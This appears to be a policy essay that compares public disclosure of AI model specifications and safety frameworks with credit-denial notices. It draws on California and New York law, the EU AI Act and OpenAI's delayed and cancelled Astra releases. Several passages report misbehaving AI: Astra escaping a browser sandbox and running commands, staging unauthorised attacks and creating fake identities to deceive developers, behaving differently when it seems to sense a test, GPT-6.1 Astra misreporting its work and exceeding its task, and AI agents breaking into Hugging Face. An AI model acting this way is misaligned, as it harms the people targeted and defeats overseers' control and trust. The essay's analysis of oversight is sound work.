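*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) generated more than 300,000 scenarios that made a model choose between two values, and gave them to twelve frontier models. Violations of the specification were 5 to 13 times as frequent in scenarios where the models disagreed most. The researchers found principles that contradicted each other, ambiguous wording, and guidance too general to separate a good answer from a poor one. Each company's models also tended to favour particular values, so something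 in training had filled the gaps in the text.

Developers can use such disagreements to find the clauses that need rewriting. Until they fix those clauses, two models could behave quite differently and developers could still claim that both follow the same document, much as two different scorecards can produce the same letters.

### Evidence that only developers have

*Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, from the AI governance research institute GovAI, distinguishes evidence about how models behave from evidence about the processes developers follow. Some of each is public. For instance, the report OpenAI published with GPT-5 includes tests of whether the model follows its instruction hierarchy, which determines whose instructions prevail in a conflict. GovAI finds significant gaps in both kinds of evidence and leaves open whether governments should regulate adherence to specifications.

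Evidence about the training process would be especially useful for telling whether a specification constrains a model. For example, a developer could train two copies of a model, one on the full specification and one on a version without a particular clause, and publish how often their answers differ. Outsiders can measure how often a finished model breaks the clause, but they can't compare it with the model the developer would have built without that clause.

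### What the law requires

The two main American laws on frontier models regulate safety frameworks and do not require developers to publish model specifications. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million whose models take more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations to train. These developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make biological weapons. They must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days.

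Under SB 53, a developer chooses the thresholds in its own framework and may change them later, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. But the Act bans materially false or misleading statements about whether a developer is following its framework, which creates a duty of accuracy comparable to Regulation B's. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The Act also protects employees who report serious dangers, but it does not let members of the public sue a developer for breaking its framework.

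New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, is similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. An office within the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks, will oversee it.

The European Union goes further by letting a regulator judge the model itself. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, assess and reduce "systemic risks", and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand access to evaluate a model, restrict its sale, and fine the developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

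Developers can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice, under which they send the European Commission a safety framework and a report on each model. The report includes the model's specification. The Commission can therefore see criteria that a developer has not published, but the public may get only a summary.

OpenAI has a separate document for these laws in California and the EU, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. When announcing it in May, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond what the law requires. The company also notes that the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently. A promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework may therefore be harder for a regulator to enforce.

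### A published threshold delays GPT-6 Astra

The clearest case of a published standard affecting a decision concerns GPT-6 Astra, a model unusually good at hacking. Under the Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

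Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that on 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level, and that it had paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. In OpenAI's later tests, Astra broke out of a hardened browser's protections and ran commands on the underlying computer, and in a separate benchmark it found two unknown flaws and used them in an attack.

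OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, concluded that Astra was the company's first model at the Critical level and that the new safeguards were good enough for release. OpenAI released the model two days later, with its most advanced hacking abilities limited to a small group of testers.

The threshold seems to have constrained OpenAI, which delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. But OpenAI might have done so even without a published threshold, because in July its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. After the break-in, OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks to make its systems more secure.

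The second half of the decision depended much more on OpenAI's judgement. The published conditions describe fairly concretely when a model is dangerous, but the test for release was whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in tests that used tricks to get help with hacking, up from 59 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but it did not cite a required refusal rate.

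OpenAI had called Astra its "most aligned model to date", partly because it never tried to break into decoy targets in an experiment where GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 56 per cent of tests. But on 28 September the UK's AI Security Institute reported that in its own simulations, Astra carried out unauthorised attacks at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. For example, it created fake identities to deceive software developers.

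*Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) describes these findings and notes that the model often seemed to know it was in a simulation. That makes the results harder to interpret, although the institute's researchers found that the model also attacked targets it had said were real. Both sets of results could be correct, since the result can depend on who chooses the test, as with credit explanations.

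### Was the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra missed public?

On the same day, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had cancelled the October release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI confirmed this to Reuters. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised task and on how it described its work to the user (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*).

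OpenAI had published general principles in its Model Spec, which already told its models to be honest with users and to respect the limits of a task, but it apparently had not published the pass mark. Jain gave neither the model's scores nor the scores it needed. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* that the model did worse than its predecessor on both evaluations, so the pass mark may have been based partly on the previous model's results.

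OpenAI's other documents don't fill the gap. The thresholds in the Preparedness Framework cover dangerous capabilities such as hacking, but the problem with GPT-6.1 Astra was its behavior. OpenAI mentions a "blocking alignment evaluation process" in its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, but that check takes place before the company's own staff use a model. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on the day of the Journal's report, sets out early guidelines for training runs and says the company is still working on a framework to codify them.

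Jain's statement therefore resembles an adverse action notice. It gives two principal reasons for the refusal but omits the scores, weights and pass mark. Outsiders can't tell how demanding the standard was, how far the model fell short, or whether OpenAI will apply the same standard next time.

The decision had downsides for OpenAI. Jackson points out that it came just before the company's developer conference and that some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models. OpenAI planned to keep building on the same underlying model, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), OpenAI's report on that model's tests, has a section on one type of deception.

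So the best example of a developer refusing to release a model involved a standard that was only partly public. This is good evidence that internal criteria can bind a company, but weaker evidence that publishing criteria makes them binding. Jackson credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that no private company should make such decisions, since a rival under commercial pressure might decide differently. In August, for example, Anthropic had insisted that its safety measures were solid enough that it did not need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

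### Criteria that a company can rewrite

A developer can also loosen its own standard before having to meet it. In May 2025, about a week before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed its security standard for the model. Under the revised policy, Anthropic's defences no longer had to stop some employees with privileged access from stealing the model. The company might have met the older standard too, but after the change nobody outside it had a reason to check.

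OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 to allow itself to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Anthropic went further in February 2026, when the third version of its policy dropped a commitment to stop training more powerful models if the company could not guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. That commitment would have been most burdensome for Anthropic when its models became dangerous.

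Revisions can also make the rules stricter. In August 2026 OpenAI rewrote its safety rules, tightened security across its research systems and paused its largest planned training run of one kind, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). A developer may also change a rule to fix it rather than to escape it, because a rule written before anyone had seen a dangerous model may turn out to be badly designed.

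Publication does make such changes visible, because anyone can compare two versions of a framework. In California, the developer must now also justify the changes. An applicant who is refused credit has nothing similar, because a lender can change its scorecard without telling anyone.

### Assessors inside the companies

Both companies have recently let outsiders check more of their work. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given employee-like access to six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators get less access and have more limited rights to publish.

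OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They each work within an agreed scope and publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Anthropic compares the METR staff to resident bank examiners, who work inside large banks for long periods. The METR staff have similar access but not the same authority. Banks must accept examiners, who can direct them to change their methods. METR is there because Anthropic invited it, and it can't order Anthropic to do anything. One advantage METR has over bank examiners is that it can publish what it finds about a named company.

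Embedded assessors could answer some questions the GPT-6.1 Astra case left open: what the pass mark was, whether OpenAI set it before seeing the results, and how close the model came. Whether the public would learn the answers depends on the agreed scope and on what the company redacts.

### How the three kinds of disclosure compare

| | Credit notice | Model specification | Safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
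| Fixed list of factors | Yes, for scored applications | No, mostly general principles | Partly: set danger thresholds, but a judgement about safeguards |
| Duty of accuracy | Yes, under Regulation B | No specific duty | Yes, in California |
| Checker with access to the model | Government examiners, who now visit less often | Embedded assessors, if within their agreed scope | Embedded assessors; the European Commission |
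| Remedy | Damages or penalties, but rarely a new decision | None specific | Fines; the EU can also restrict a model |
| Person who can complain | The refused applicant | Any user, but with no right to an answer | Employees, with legal protection |

Of the three, model specifications have the weakest support on nearly every line, but they are the easiest for outsiders to test. Anyone with access to a public model can ask it thousands of questions and count how often it breaks a rule. Refused applicants can't test a lender's model this way, and nobody can rerun a release decision.

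Safety frameworks cover far fewer decisions than credit notices do. Lenders make millions of small decisions, so an examiner can check a sample and estimate how often the stated reasons are wrong. A frontier developer makes perhaps a handful of major release decisions a year, which is far too few to estimate an error rate this way. But experts can spend weeks on each one, which would be impractical for individual loans.

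Lending and model release also differ in who is harmed by a mistake. A lender that wrongly refuses a loan harms the applicant, who receives a notice and has a reason to dispute the decision. A developer that wrongly refuses to release a model mainly harms itself. A wrong approval could harm a great many people who never applied for anything and would receive no notice, and some of them may never find out that the model was involved. A duty modelled on credit notices would therefore require developers to explain refusals, but the public most needs an explanation when a developer decides that a model is safe.

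Like a targeted summary, such an explanation should focus on where the company's interests differ from the public's. Developers and the public already agree on most of a model specification, such as that models should be honest and helpful. They are more likely to disagree about how much risk justifies delaying a profitable model. A useful disclosure would list the tests that could have stopped the release, the pass mark for each, the date the company set that mark, and the model's score.
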